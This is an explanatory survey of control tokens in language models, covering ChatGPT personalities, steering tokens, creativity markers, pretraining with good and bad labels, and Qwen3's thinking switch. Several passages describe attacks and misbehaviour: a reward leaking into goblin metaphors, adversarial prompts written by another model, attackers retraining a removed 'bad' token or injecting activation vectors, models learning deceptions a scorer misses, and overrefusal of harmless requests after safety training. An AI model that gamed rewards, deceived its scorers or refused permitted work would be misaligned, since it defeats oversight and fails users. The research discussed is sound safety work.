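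OpenAI describes Cynical as "Sarcastic and dry" but says it still gives direct, practical answers when it matters. In the company's sample replies, the default answer about photosynthesis compares plants to solar panels that make sugar. The Cynical answer begins "Plants have figured out how to eat sunlight, which is frankly showing off".

The setting applies to every chat, including existing ones, but not to everything ChatGPT writes. If a user has chosen Cynical and asks for an email draft or code, ChatGPT should write it in a tone that suits the task. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can also weaken or override the personality. OpenAI says personalities don't affect what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows, though its help page gives sample replies and no measurements.

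OpenAI does not say how Cynical works. It may be only a system prompt, or OpenAI may have trained the model specifically for it. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* tells developers who want something similar to write the personality into the system prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the separate settings for more or less warmth and enthusiasm probably extend users' custom instructions.

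OpenAI has explained more about "Nerdy", a personality it has since withdrawn, because Nerdy caused a problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had begun often using goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

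Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language, and during reinforcement learning the model also received a reward for a nerdy style whenever that prompt was present. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received higher rewards than other answers to the same problem.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy mode. As training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward never applied. This is an example of mode leakage in a widely used product. OpenAI suggests that later training can make it worse, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company found many answers mentioning goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

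OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had that setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

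## Newer style tokens: combined instructions and creative passages

The chatbot with 217 styles took one label at a time, and the label applied to the whole reply. Two 2026 studies relax these limits. The first, from January, trains tokens that a user can combine, for example to get a short answer in French. In the second, from August, the model itself marks the parts of a reply where its wording should be freer.

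### Turning an instruction into a token

Radevski and colleagues match each token to its written instruction by self-distillation, in which the same frozen model acts as both teacher and student. They run it twice on a question $x$ and an answer $y$. In the first run, the teacher, a written instruction $I_b$ such as "Answer in French" follows the question. In the second, the student, the token's vector $e_b$ takes its place. Training adjusts the vector to lower the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

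$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = T^2\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(y \mid x, I_b)\,\|\,P(y \mid x, e_b)\right)$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, set to 10, and the software divides the model's scores for the next token by it before turning them into probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores 5 points apart, the weaker one would have a probability of 0.7 percent at a temperature of 1 and 38 percent at 10. The student therefore also has to match the teacher on tokens the model would rarely choose. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperature.

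The vector starts as the average of the instruction's word embeddings, so it begins close to the right meaning. Radevski and colleagues wrote ten versions of each instruction and picked one at random for each training example, so that the vector wouldn't depend on one wording. After training, the vector for French was still closer to the ordinary word "French" than to anything else in the vocabulary.

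For single behaviours, the tokens worked about as well as the instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied 91.1 percent of the time with a token and 90.4 percent with an instruction. For a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 92.0 and 91.7.

### A token for "and"

Two of these tokens often interfere with each other when placed side by side, because each was trained separately. Radevski and colleagues therefore train one more vector, "and", to join them. The teacher receives both written instructions, and the student receives the two tokens with "and" between them. The behaviour tokens stay frozen at this stage, so training has to find a single "and" vector that works for many pairs.

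The "and" vector starts at zero. To keep it from becoming a copy of a behaviour token, the loss includes an orthogonality term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda \sum_{b} \left(\frac{e_{\text{and}} \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_{\text{and}} \rVert\, \lVert e_b \rVert}\right)^2$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the "and" token and a behaviour token. Its square is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

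The tests covered 15 behaviours, each of which set the language, word count, letter case or sentence count. Four of them (German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences) had their own tokens but were not used to train the "and" token. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied every constraint at once, averaged over the possible orders. "Familiar" combinations contain only behaviours used to train "and", while "new" ones contain at least one of those four.

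| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |
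| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |

The new combinations are inherently harder, since accuracy with written instructions also falls by 19 points. Tokens with the trained "and" lose 14 points. One of the new combinations, German in title case, conflicts with the German rule of capitalising only nouns. The adapters in the last row are small sets of extra weights, trained separately for each behaviour and then merged. A method that adds vectors to the model's activations fared worst, with under 2 percent accuracy even on familiar pairs and mostly broken output.

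Tokens alone clearly beat written instructions only on the Qwen models. On new combinations of three, tokens alone did slightly worse than instructions on OLMo, Gemma and the larger Llama model. Using both beat instructions alone on every model, by 2.4 to 12.7 points.

The order of the tokens also matters more as their number grows. With a fourth behaviour, wrapping the answer in JSON, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53.5 percent with tokens and 64.4 percent with instructions. The best and worst orders of the same tokens differed by an average of 60 points.

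I would trust the trained "and" more than the orthogonality term. In tests on a smaller Qwen model, the term raised accuracy on new pairs from 55.2 to 70.8 percent when "and" started from the embedding of the ordinary word. When "and" started from zero, as in the standard method, the term added only about 2 points. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or 1 instead of 0.5, accuracy was lower than without the term.

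Software can check all of these behaviours. Radevski and colleagues did not test tone, so their study does not show whether a "sarcastic" token would combine with a "French" one.

### Teaching a model to mark its own creative passages

Training a model to follow instructions makes its replies better but also more alike. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew ten replies per prompt from two versions of Llama 3 8B. The pretrained version gave 8.13 replies with distinct meanings on average, compared with 2.58 for the chat version. A reward model scored the quality of the pretrained version's replies at 1.28 and the chat version's at 7.62.

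Their method, BACo, switches between the pretrained and chat versions as it writes. If the chat version's top choice for the next token is punctuation or formatting, BACo uses the chat version. Otherwise, it uses the pretrained version when that version's top choice has a probability below a set threshold, and the chat version when it doesn't. Raising the threshold gives more variety. The drawback is that both models have to run.

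In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) used BACo to make training data for a single model. They generated three replies to each of 4,000 writing prompts and recorded which version supplied each token. They put start-creativity and end-creativity markers around every stretch from the pretrained version. They also marked stretches to which the two versions gave almost the same probability. In an invented sentence such as "The lighthouse keeper collected spoons", the markers might enclose only "collected spoons".

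Finally, they fine-tuned the chat version on the 12,000 marked replies. The resulting model writes the markers itself, as ordinary tokens. Wang and colleagues found that BACo used the pretrained version most at the start of a text, when the characters and setting are still undecided, so the markers are probably most common there too.

### Counting the differences between stories

Two stories can share few words and still have the same plot. Sahu and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores wording, so they had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, represent each story as a graph. The nodes are characters, places, objects and events, and the edges record who did what to whom, what caused what and which event came next. Names become labels like "Character1", so renaming the hero doesn't change the graph.

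The graph edit distance (GED) between stories $A$ and $B$ is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. A change adds, deletes or relabels a node or an edge. Dividing by the size of the larger graph, counted in nodes and edges, keeps long stories from scoring higher just because they are long:

$$\text{nGED}(G_A, G_B) = \frac{\text{GED}(G_A, G_B)}{\max(|G_A|, |G_B|)}$$

The diversity score for a prompt is the average score over all pairs of its stories. In the paper's examples, a story retold with synonyms scores 0. Having a guard lock a gate instead of closing it is one edit and scores 0.10. Moving Alice's breakfast from before she leaves the house to after takes four edits and scores 0.45.

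GPT-5 mini estimates these distances rather than calculating them exactly. On 50 stories, its average was close to the average from a program that computed the distances from extracted graphs. Sahu and colleagues also compared the measure with a ranking of story pairs, which ran from identical stories through synonym swaps and reversed events to unrelated stories. The measure's correlation with the ranking was 0.889, compared with 0.852 for the best standard measure. This check slightly favours the new measure, because the ranking treats reordered events as a bigger difference than changed words, and GPT-5 mini's prompt includes the same rule.

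### Results on stories and mathematics

The next table compares each chat model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on the BACo text without markers and one on the same text with markers. Diversity is the graph measure, and relevance to the prompt is a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Diversity: original | No markers | Markers | Relevance: original | No markers | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
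| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.523 | 0.545 | 3.99 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 4.26 | 2.76 | 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 | 0.396 | 0.483 | 4.91 | 3.85 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.475 | 0.498 | 3.36 | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 | 0.376 | 0.478 | 4.76 | 4.17 | 4.01 |

The version with markers had the most varied plots on all five models. On Llama, though, most of the gain came from the text itself. The paper's introduction gives Llama's gain over the original as 63 percent, but the figures in the table work out to 49 percent.

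Training without markers reduced relevance much more than training with them on three of the Qwen models. The markers may help in the same way as source labels, by identifying which kind of text the model is learning from so that it doesn't have to blend the two kinds.

Relevance fell below the original on all five models, so Sahu and colleagues are too generous when they say the method doesn't sacrifice quality. But a separate reward model for writing quality scored the marked version higher than the original on four of the five.

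Four of the original Llama model's five printed stories about the only person who remembers yesterday open with "I woke up to an eerie silence", while the trained model used that opening once. Three annotators compared sets of five stories for 50 prompts. They judged the trained model's sets more creative 70.3 percent of the time and more diverse 57.4 percent of the time, though the difference in diversity was not significant. The annotators agreed with each other on quality less often than expected by chance, so Sahu and colleagues dropped that question.

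Variety can also help reinforcement learning. Sahu and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, eight in this case, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight take the same wrong approach, there is nothing to reinforce. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its CreativeInstruct version on competition problems from the MATH dataset, then tested both on unseen MATH problems and on problems from AMC, a math competition.

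| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | AMC before | AMC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.8% |
| CreativeInstruct | 42.4% | 45.9% | 42.8% | 47.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised both models' MATH scores by 3.5 points, so CreativeInstruct's lead there comes entirely from the earlier fine-tuning. The support for the variety argument comes from AMC, where the CreativeInstruct model gained 5.0 points and the original model gained 0.6. These are averages of three runs. Sahu and colleagues did not include the version trained without markers in this comparison, so the gain may come from the BACo text alone. They also don't report whether the model writes creativity markers when it solves math problems.

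### Who places the switch

With steering tokens, the user or developer chooses the behaviour, and it applies to the whole reply. This suits a choice like replying in French, which the user can make in advance. A user who asks for a story can't say in advance which words should be surprising, so it makes sense to let the model decide, as it does when it writes a refusal token before declining a request.

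The user gives up some control in exchange, because CreativeInstruct has no equivalent of BACo's adjustable threshold for variety. CreativeInstruct's training changes the model's weights, so the freer writing also becomes part of the default mode.

A developer could try blocking the start marker to get plainer text or forcing it to get stranger text, though Sahu and colleagues tested neither. Their comparison shows that including markers in the training data usually helped, but it doesn't show that writing a marker makes the next words freer.

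### What a token adds to a written instruction

A steering token copies the effect of an instruction, so its clearest advantage is that it is shorter. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) reports that one trained vector can replace a long system prompt while keeping the role, style and task rules it set. Radevski and colleagues found that adding steering tokens to written instructions also raised accuracy, but they did not test whether repeating the instruction would have helped as much.

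A token can do more if it learns from examples. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words this way in a frozen 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Depending on which word filled the blank, "Give me a ___ answer" produced, for example, flattery or a wrong answer. They then asked the model about each word, had a stronger model turn its replies into a written instruction, and tried that instruction in place of the word.

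Across seven behaviours, the new words moved the model on average 92 percent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples, and the written instructions moved it 83 percent. The new words' whole lead comes from one behaviour, overusing the word "like", where they reached 103 percent and the instructions 32 percent. Without it, the averages are 90 percent for the new words and 92 percent for the instructions. A person could have written a better instruction for that behaviour, such as "use the word 'like' a lot".

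Tokens are most useful for qualities that are hard to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues trained one to produce answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The token succeeded 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for a prompt with five examples. For short answers, which are easy to describe, the examples did better, with 92.2 percent success compared with 73.6 percent for a token.

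Sahu and colleagues did not compare CreativeInstruct with prompting the original model to be more creative or varied. One prompting method, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for many answers at once. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) used verbalized sampling on chat models and on versions of them with some layers restored to their pretrained weights. The restored versions gave more varied answers to the same prompt, which suggests that changing the weights can add variety beyond what this prompt produces alone.

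## Pretraining with tokens for good and bad text

A label in pretraining can also record a judgment about the text, such as whether it is insulting. Web text contains insults, private addresses and badly written code, and an ordinary model learns to imitate all of it. Developers usually delete some of this text before pretraining, or train the model afterwards not to reproduce it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead kept the text, marked each sentence as good or bad during pretraining, and then asked the model only for good sentences.

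### Labelling each sentence

An automatic scorer rates each sentence of prose or line of code. Those that score at or above a threshold get a "good" token in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" token. The table shows an invented passage with invented examples of scores from a toxicity classifier, which estimates the probability that a comment is rude or disrespectful.

| Sentence | Toxicity | Token |
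|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again. | 0.0004 | good |
| The driver is a complete idiot. | 0.96 | bad |
| We got home at nine and I fell asleep on the sofa. | 0.0009 | bad |

The last sentence is harmless but gets the "bad" token because the threshold is so strict. Korbak and colleagues list a toxicity threshold of 0.00056, which only about the safest 5 percent of sentences passed, so most of the text marked "bad" was probably harmless. For personal data and code style, a sentence or line counted as good if the checker found no violation.

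Suppose a document has $k$ sentences $x^1, \dots, x^k$ with labels $c^1, \dots, c^k$, and $h^i$ stands for everything before label $i$. The loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[\log \pi(c^i \mid h^i) + \log \pi(x^i \mid h^i, c^i)\right]$$

The term with $x^i$ is ordinary conditional training, as in CTRL, except that CTRL used one code for a whole sequence. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better. The term with $c^i$ trains the model to predict the label itself, so before each sentence the model estimates how likely that sentence is to be bad.

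To get good text, the software starts with the "good" token and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero. Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1 percent of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

### Five ways to use the scores

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues gave them three separate tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal data, and following PEP8, the style guide for the programming language Python. For each task, they compared ordinary training with five methods that use the scores:

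- Conditional training adds the "good" and "bad" tokens.
- Filtering drops every document with a low average score and repeats the rest until the model has seen 3.32 billion tokens. It kept roughly the best quarter of the documents, so the model read each of them about four times.
- Unlikelihood training treats good sentences as usual but makes each token of a bad sentence less likely, by raising $\log(1 - \pi)$ for that token instead of $\log \pi$.
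- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) multiplies each sentence's part of the loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its score, so that bad sentences count for less.
- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) works like RWR but first subtracts the score the model expected.

Each model then generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt. Their average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training scored best on every task except code style, where filtering did better.

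RWR and AWR helped only a little. For toxicity, RWR's effect was small because even the most toxic sentence kept $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, of its normal weight. The score $R$ ran from $-1$ for a sentence that is certainly toxic to 0 for one that is certainly not, and $\beta$ was 1.

The classifier that labelled the training text also scored the results, a weakness shared with the chatbot with 217 styles. The code style test has less of this problem because its checker applies the written rules of PEP8.

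Conditional training reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table shows the average scores.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
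| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so RWR on toxicity lost most of the benefit of pretraining. The scores for ordinary training, conditional training and filtering differed by at most 1.1 points, which is about equal to or slightly more than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

The results were worse on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the models trained with feedback generally solved fewer problems than the ordinary model. Only the model trained with filtering matched it, and only with 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering, RWR or AWR. The "good" token in this task marked tidy formatting, which has little to do with whether a program works.

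### Labels from the start or near the end

Developers usually add human feedback after pretraining. To test whether this is too late, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of ordinary pretraining and trained them on labelled text for the rest.

On the personal-data task, the detector found 13 items per 10,000 characters with labels throughout training, 18 with labels for the second half and 23 with labels for about the last tenth. The detector also counts names of people, places and organisations, so many of these items were probably not private.

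The paper says the model that scored 0.0023 had 3.3 billion tokens of labelled training. This must be a mistake, because 3.3 billion is the budget for the entire run. The setup description gives 300 million tokens, and the figure captions give 330 million.

Labelling throughout pretraining also gave better results on toxicity, but the comparison is a little unfair to late labelling. The two control tokens were new to the half-trained models, whose performance dropped for about the first 100 million tokens after the switch, around a third of the shorter run. The late models also saw fewer labels in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from that of having more labelled text.

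The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual way to train a chatbot on human feedback. Korbak and colleagues tried it but couldn't get competitive results. Their experiment therefore shows that early labels beat late labels in a small model, but not that they beat the methods developers normally use.

### Prompts written to break the model

A model that rarely writes insults on its own may still write them when a prompt is designed to elicit them. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, write prompts meant to cause bad replies. In each round, the software scored every prompt by the average badness of the replies it caused. It then drew four prompts, favouring those that caused the worst replies, and used InstructGPT to generate 20 more like them.

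After ten rounds, the average score on toxicity and personal data was still up to ten times lower with conditional training than with ordinary training. Unlikelihood training did even better on toxicity, though it was the least robust method on personal data. But the scores of all five methods kept rising each round without levelling off.

The most effective prompts the paper prints are less reassuring than the averages. The table shows the average score of replies to each model's worst prompt.

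| Task | Ordinary training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the search found a worse prompt for the labelled model than for the ordinary model. The labelled model's worst personal-data prompts were lists of email addresses, which it presumably continued. The code scores are harder to interpret because they include violations in the prompt itself.

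The token's position probably contributed to these failures. The software put "good" at the start of the input, followed by the hostile prompt and then the reply. The insult therefore came right after a label that had only preceded very safe sentences in training. When the label and the text conflicted, the model sometimes followed the text.

### Labelling bad text or deleting it

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the good mode with Bayes' rule, in the same form that PPLM uses. The good mode is the ordinary distribution of text, with each text weighted by its chance of getting the "good" label. A filter that kept only the good sentences would aim for the same distribution, so with unlimited training text, labelling and filtering should produce much the same sentences, even though filtering seems safer because a model can't imitate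 what it has never read.

Labelling has an advantage over filtering because real training text is limited. The filtered model had to learn everything from a quarter of the documents, while the labelled model could also learn grammar and facts from the rest. Filtering whole documents can also remove a long, useful page because of a few nasty comments at the bottom, whereas sentence labels can mark only the comments.

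Labelling also lets the model train on good sentences that follow bad ones. It can learn from these how to reply calmly to an insult, which probably helps when a user is rude. If a model was trained only on polite documents, an insult in the prompt is unlike its training data, so its reply is harder to predict.

There is also evidence that a model needs to train on some bad text to recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained with more toxic text became better at classifying it, and their internal representation of toxicity became less mixed up with other features. They wrote more toxic text at first, but later training removed this tendency more easily. Too much toxic text may reverse this benefit.

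Filtering can work better when it targets a subject rather than a manner of writing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models that were trained to refuse medical questions after medical content was removed from their pretraining data. Removing individual tokens made the refusals easier to teach, while removing whole documents made them harder to teach. According to the paper, this is because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for insults, which mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless text.

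Deletion also makes sense when nobody should have the knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that strict filtering can leave a model with very little knowledge of a chosen technical topic. But in its own experiments, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussions of misbehaving ones. The paper suggests combining the two approaches and deleting only especially harmful material.

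A model that has learned bad text under a label can still write it. This hardly matters for a mild problem like messy code. But labeling instructions for making a weapon would leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, and anyone who could switch modes could use it.

### What the "bad" token produces

With a strict threshold for the "good" label, the "bad" token is only a weak switch toward bad text. Suppose 10 percent of sentences are offensive, and the "good" label goes to one in 20 of the harmless sentences and to none of the offensive ones. The "bad" label then covers all the offensive sentences and 95 percent of the harmless ones, so 10.5 percent of the sentences labelled "bad" are offensive, barely more than the 10 percent in the text as a whole.

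When the researchers tried the "bad" token, the model tended to write toxic text, though not every time. They did not systematically compare what the model could do in each mode. It would be useful to know, for example, whether the good mode is worse at describing a crime or quoting an angry letter.

The good mode may have side effects, because the safest 5 percent of sentences may be unusually bland or formal. Conditional training made the models' vocabulary slightly less varied.

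A more lenient threshold would make the bad mode worse. If 90 percent of the harmless sentences in the example got the "good" label, half of the remaining text would be offensive. The developer would have a large supply of good text but also a switch for bad behaviour, which a software error or a leak of the model's weights could expose.

One proposed safeguard is to remove the "bad" token from the vocabulary and erase its embedding before releasing the model, so that nobody could use it to select the bad mode. A stronger version would also block the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the embedding.

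Deleting the "bad" token's embedding would prevent accidents and casual misuse, but I doubt it would stop a determined attacker who has the weights. The embedding is only an input vector, and the weights that turn it into toxic text would remain. The work on steering tokens shows that training a new vector for a frozen model takes little compute, so an attacker could collect some toxic text and train a replacement. Ordinary prompts can also cause bad replies, as prompts written by InstructGPT did even after the software had blocked the "bad" token.

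Deleting the token would also remove a possible warning that a conversation is going wrong. The model learned to predict its labels, so the probability it assigns to "bad" before a sentence might rise when this happens. Software could monitor that probability while preventing the model from writing the token. A developer who offers the model only through a hosted service could keep the token for this purpose and block users from inserting it.

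### From insults to deceit

Some supporters want to use the same method to keep models honest. A developer would use a classifier to label deceitful sentences in the training text, then block the "deceit" token. This would turn the problem of controlling a model into one of finding deceit in human writing. The people who wrote that text weren't trying to fool the classifier, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can earn reward by finding deceptions that its scorer misses.

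This is a good reason to try labelling, but the 2023 experiments are weak evidence that it would work for deceit. Their labels covered things a simple program can usually detect from the sentence alone. A lie and an honest mistake can use exactly the same words, so a classifier for deceit would need to know the facts and guess what the writer believed.

The classifier would also have to distinguish deceit from writing about deceit. If it marked every description of a scam as deceitful, the model couldn't warn anyone about scams in its good mode. If the model later learned to deceive in ways that people rarely write down, the label might not cover them.

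Another problem with broader labels such as "good behaviour" is that people disagree about when they apply. Korbak cites two studies in which people comparing a model's outputs agreed with each other only 68 and 72 percent of the time. A single threshold hides this disagreement because it gives each sentence one label for every future user.

### Larger models

Google tried toxicity tokens soon afterwards in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results even though it added the tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining text. Others have since used similar tokens to mark the quality of training data or whether people approved of a reply.

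In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a tag for harmful text in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as in the 2023 experiments. They inserted the tag only at potentially harmful passages. When the model writes, a search procedure chooses continuations that make the tag unlikely to come next. The search relies on the model's own predictions of the tag, so it would stop working if the developer deleted the tag.

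Besides adding the tag, Maini and colleagues filtered the training text and had another model rewrite harmful passages in a safer context. For example, the model turned the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the most harmful texts into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request, and into articles with a moral lesson.

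With all of these changes, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, with no loss on standard tests of ability, but the model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. These figures reflect all the changes together, so they don't show how much the tag contributed. Maini and colleagues also report that if a model learns such a tag only in fine-tuning, later fine-tuning on harmless data can undo that learning. This fits the earlier finding that it is better to use labels from the start.

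Castillo and colleagues replaced the two labels with 844 features of the upcoming text, in a model with 3 billion parameters. Their design also addresses the conflict between a "good" token and a hostile prompt. The features go into a separate part of the network that the rest of the model can read but not change, so text in the prompt can't overwrite the setting.

They tested this by asking for a concept in the reply and letting an automated attacker add text to the prompt to keep the concept out. Their model kept 92 percent of its original score for the concept. Two stronger models of similar size, given the request as a written instruction, kept 26 and 19 percent. Another attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, removed 2 of 37 concepts from their model's replies and 21 of 47 from the replies of a model they had fine-tuned to follow such written instructions.

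Part of this advantage could come from differences in training data, so Castillo and colleagues also compared two models of about 400 million parameters trained on the same text. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model with the separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after the various attacks on its input, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

An attacker who could also write vectors directly into the model's inner layers removed most of the steering. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.0 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while an older model of similar size with the same kind of fine-tuning scored 38.6 percent. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating their training text nearly ten times. Their tests measured whether a requested concept stayed in the reply, so they don't show how well the channel would keep toxic or deceitful text out.

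## The switch between thinking and answering directly

The most widely used mode token today sets whether a model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model first tries and checks approaches in a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, then writes a shorter answer for the user. The reasoning helps with hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones, so many developers offer a way to turn it off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) lists an official thinking mode for 13 of the 21 open multimodal models it tested.

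In April 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of open models, each with both modes in one set of weights. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), thinking raised the largest model's score from 40.1 to 85.7 percent on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, but only from 89.2 to 92.7 percent on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

### How Qwen3 combines the modes

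Qwen's developers taught the larger models to reason before they added the direct mode. They fine-tuned each model on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the next stage, "thinking mode fusion", they fine-tuned it again on a mixture of replies with and without thinking. The model wrote the thinking examples itself, which helped it keep the reasoning it had already learned.

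Qwen3 writes its chain of thought in a thinking block between two reserved tokens. In training examples of direct answers, the user's message contained the flag "/no_think", and the reply began with an empty thinking block. In training examples with thinking, the message contained "/think" or no flag, so the model thinks by default. Some longer training conversations contained several flags, and the model learned to obey the latest one.

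A user can turn thinking off by typing "/no_think". A developer can instead change a setting that makes the prompt template start the reply with an empty thinking block, so the model continues as if it had already finished thinking. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* contrasts this with earlier reasoning models, which put the thinking marker in every reply. The setting keeps the block empty, but the model can still reason in the answer that follows, so Qwen's claim that the setting strictly prevents thinking content is true only of the block.

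After fusion, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 percent on Qwen's own test of switching modes during a conversation. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which included a reward for obeying the flags, raised this to 98.9 percent. Over the two stages, the thinking mode's AIME score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 percent, while its instruction-following score rose from 73.0 to 85.0.

The smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. They first trained on the larger models' replies in each mode, then generated their own replies and adjusted their predictions to match a larger model's. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this second step took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

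Fusion also enabled the models to answer from unfinished reasoning, although nobody had trained them directly to do so. The software cuts the thinking short and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited, and the model then answers. A user can therefore set a thinking budget in tokens, and the largest model's scores rose smoothly as the budget grew.

In July 2025, Qwen released updated models that each supported only one mode, called "Instruct" and "Thinking". Later Qwen models brought the switch back.

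### Budgets and effort levels

Some current models have more than an on-off switch. *S1Arena-MM* describes a line in Qwen3.8-27B's prompt that sets the reasoning effort, and a thinking flag in the prompt of Google's Gemma 4. When the testers left these in place but supplied an empty thought block, the models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video than with thinking properly switched off. An empty block apparently works best when the rest of the prompt also turns thinking off.

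Thinking can lower accuracy when the token limit is small. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a set of school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens per reply, including any thinking. Accuracy was 87.5 percent without thinking and 18.0 percent with it, because 98.6 percent of the thinking replies reached the limit. The thinking mode caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

Allowing more thinking can help on longer tasks. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models coordinate their actions on a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4 percent of games without thinking, 30.6 percent with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 59.7 percent with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking reduced the number of teams that ran out of time, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109 in 216 games.

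### Thinking outside the block

The no-think mode is useful only if the model answers directly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the BACo team) tested this with Qwen3-8B. In one example, the model left the thinking block empty, began solving a geometry problem in its answer, wrote "Wait — this is not correct" and ended with the wrong number. With thinking on, it got the problem right.

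Researchers measured this kind of mode leakage by reply length and by the number of reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B in no-think mode averaged 958 tokens per reply and produced 646 reflection words in total. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, averaged 703 tokens and produced none.

The total of 646 reflection words is small relative to the number of answers. The reported accuracies are possible only if the model answered each problem at least ten times, so it used at most about one reflection word for every eight answers. In thinking mode, the total was 83,703. The two models also belong to different generations, so Qwen3-8B's longer answers could be due to other changes in its training.

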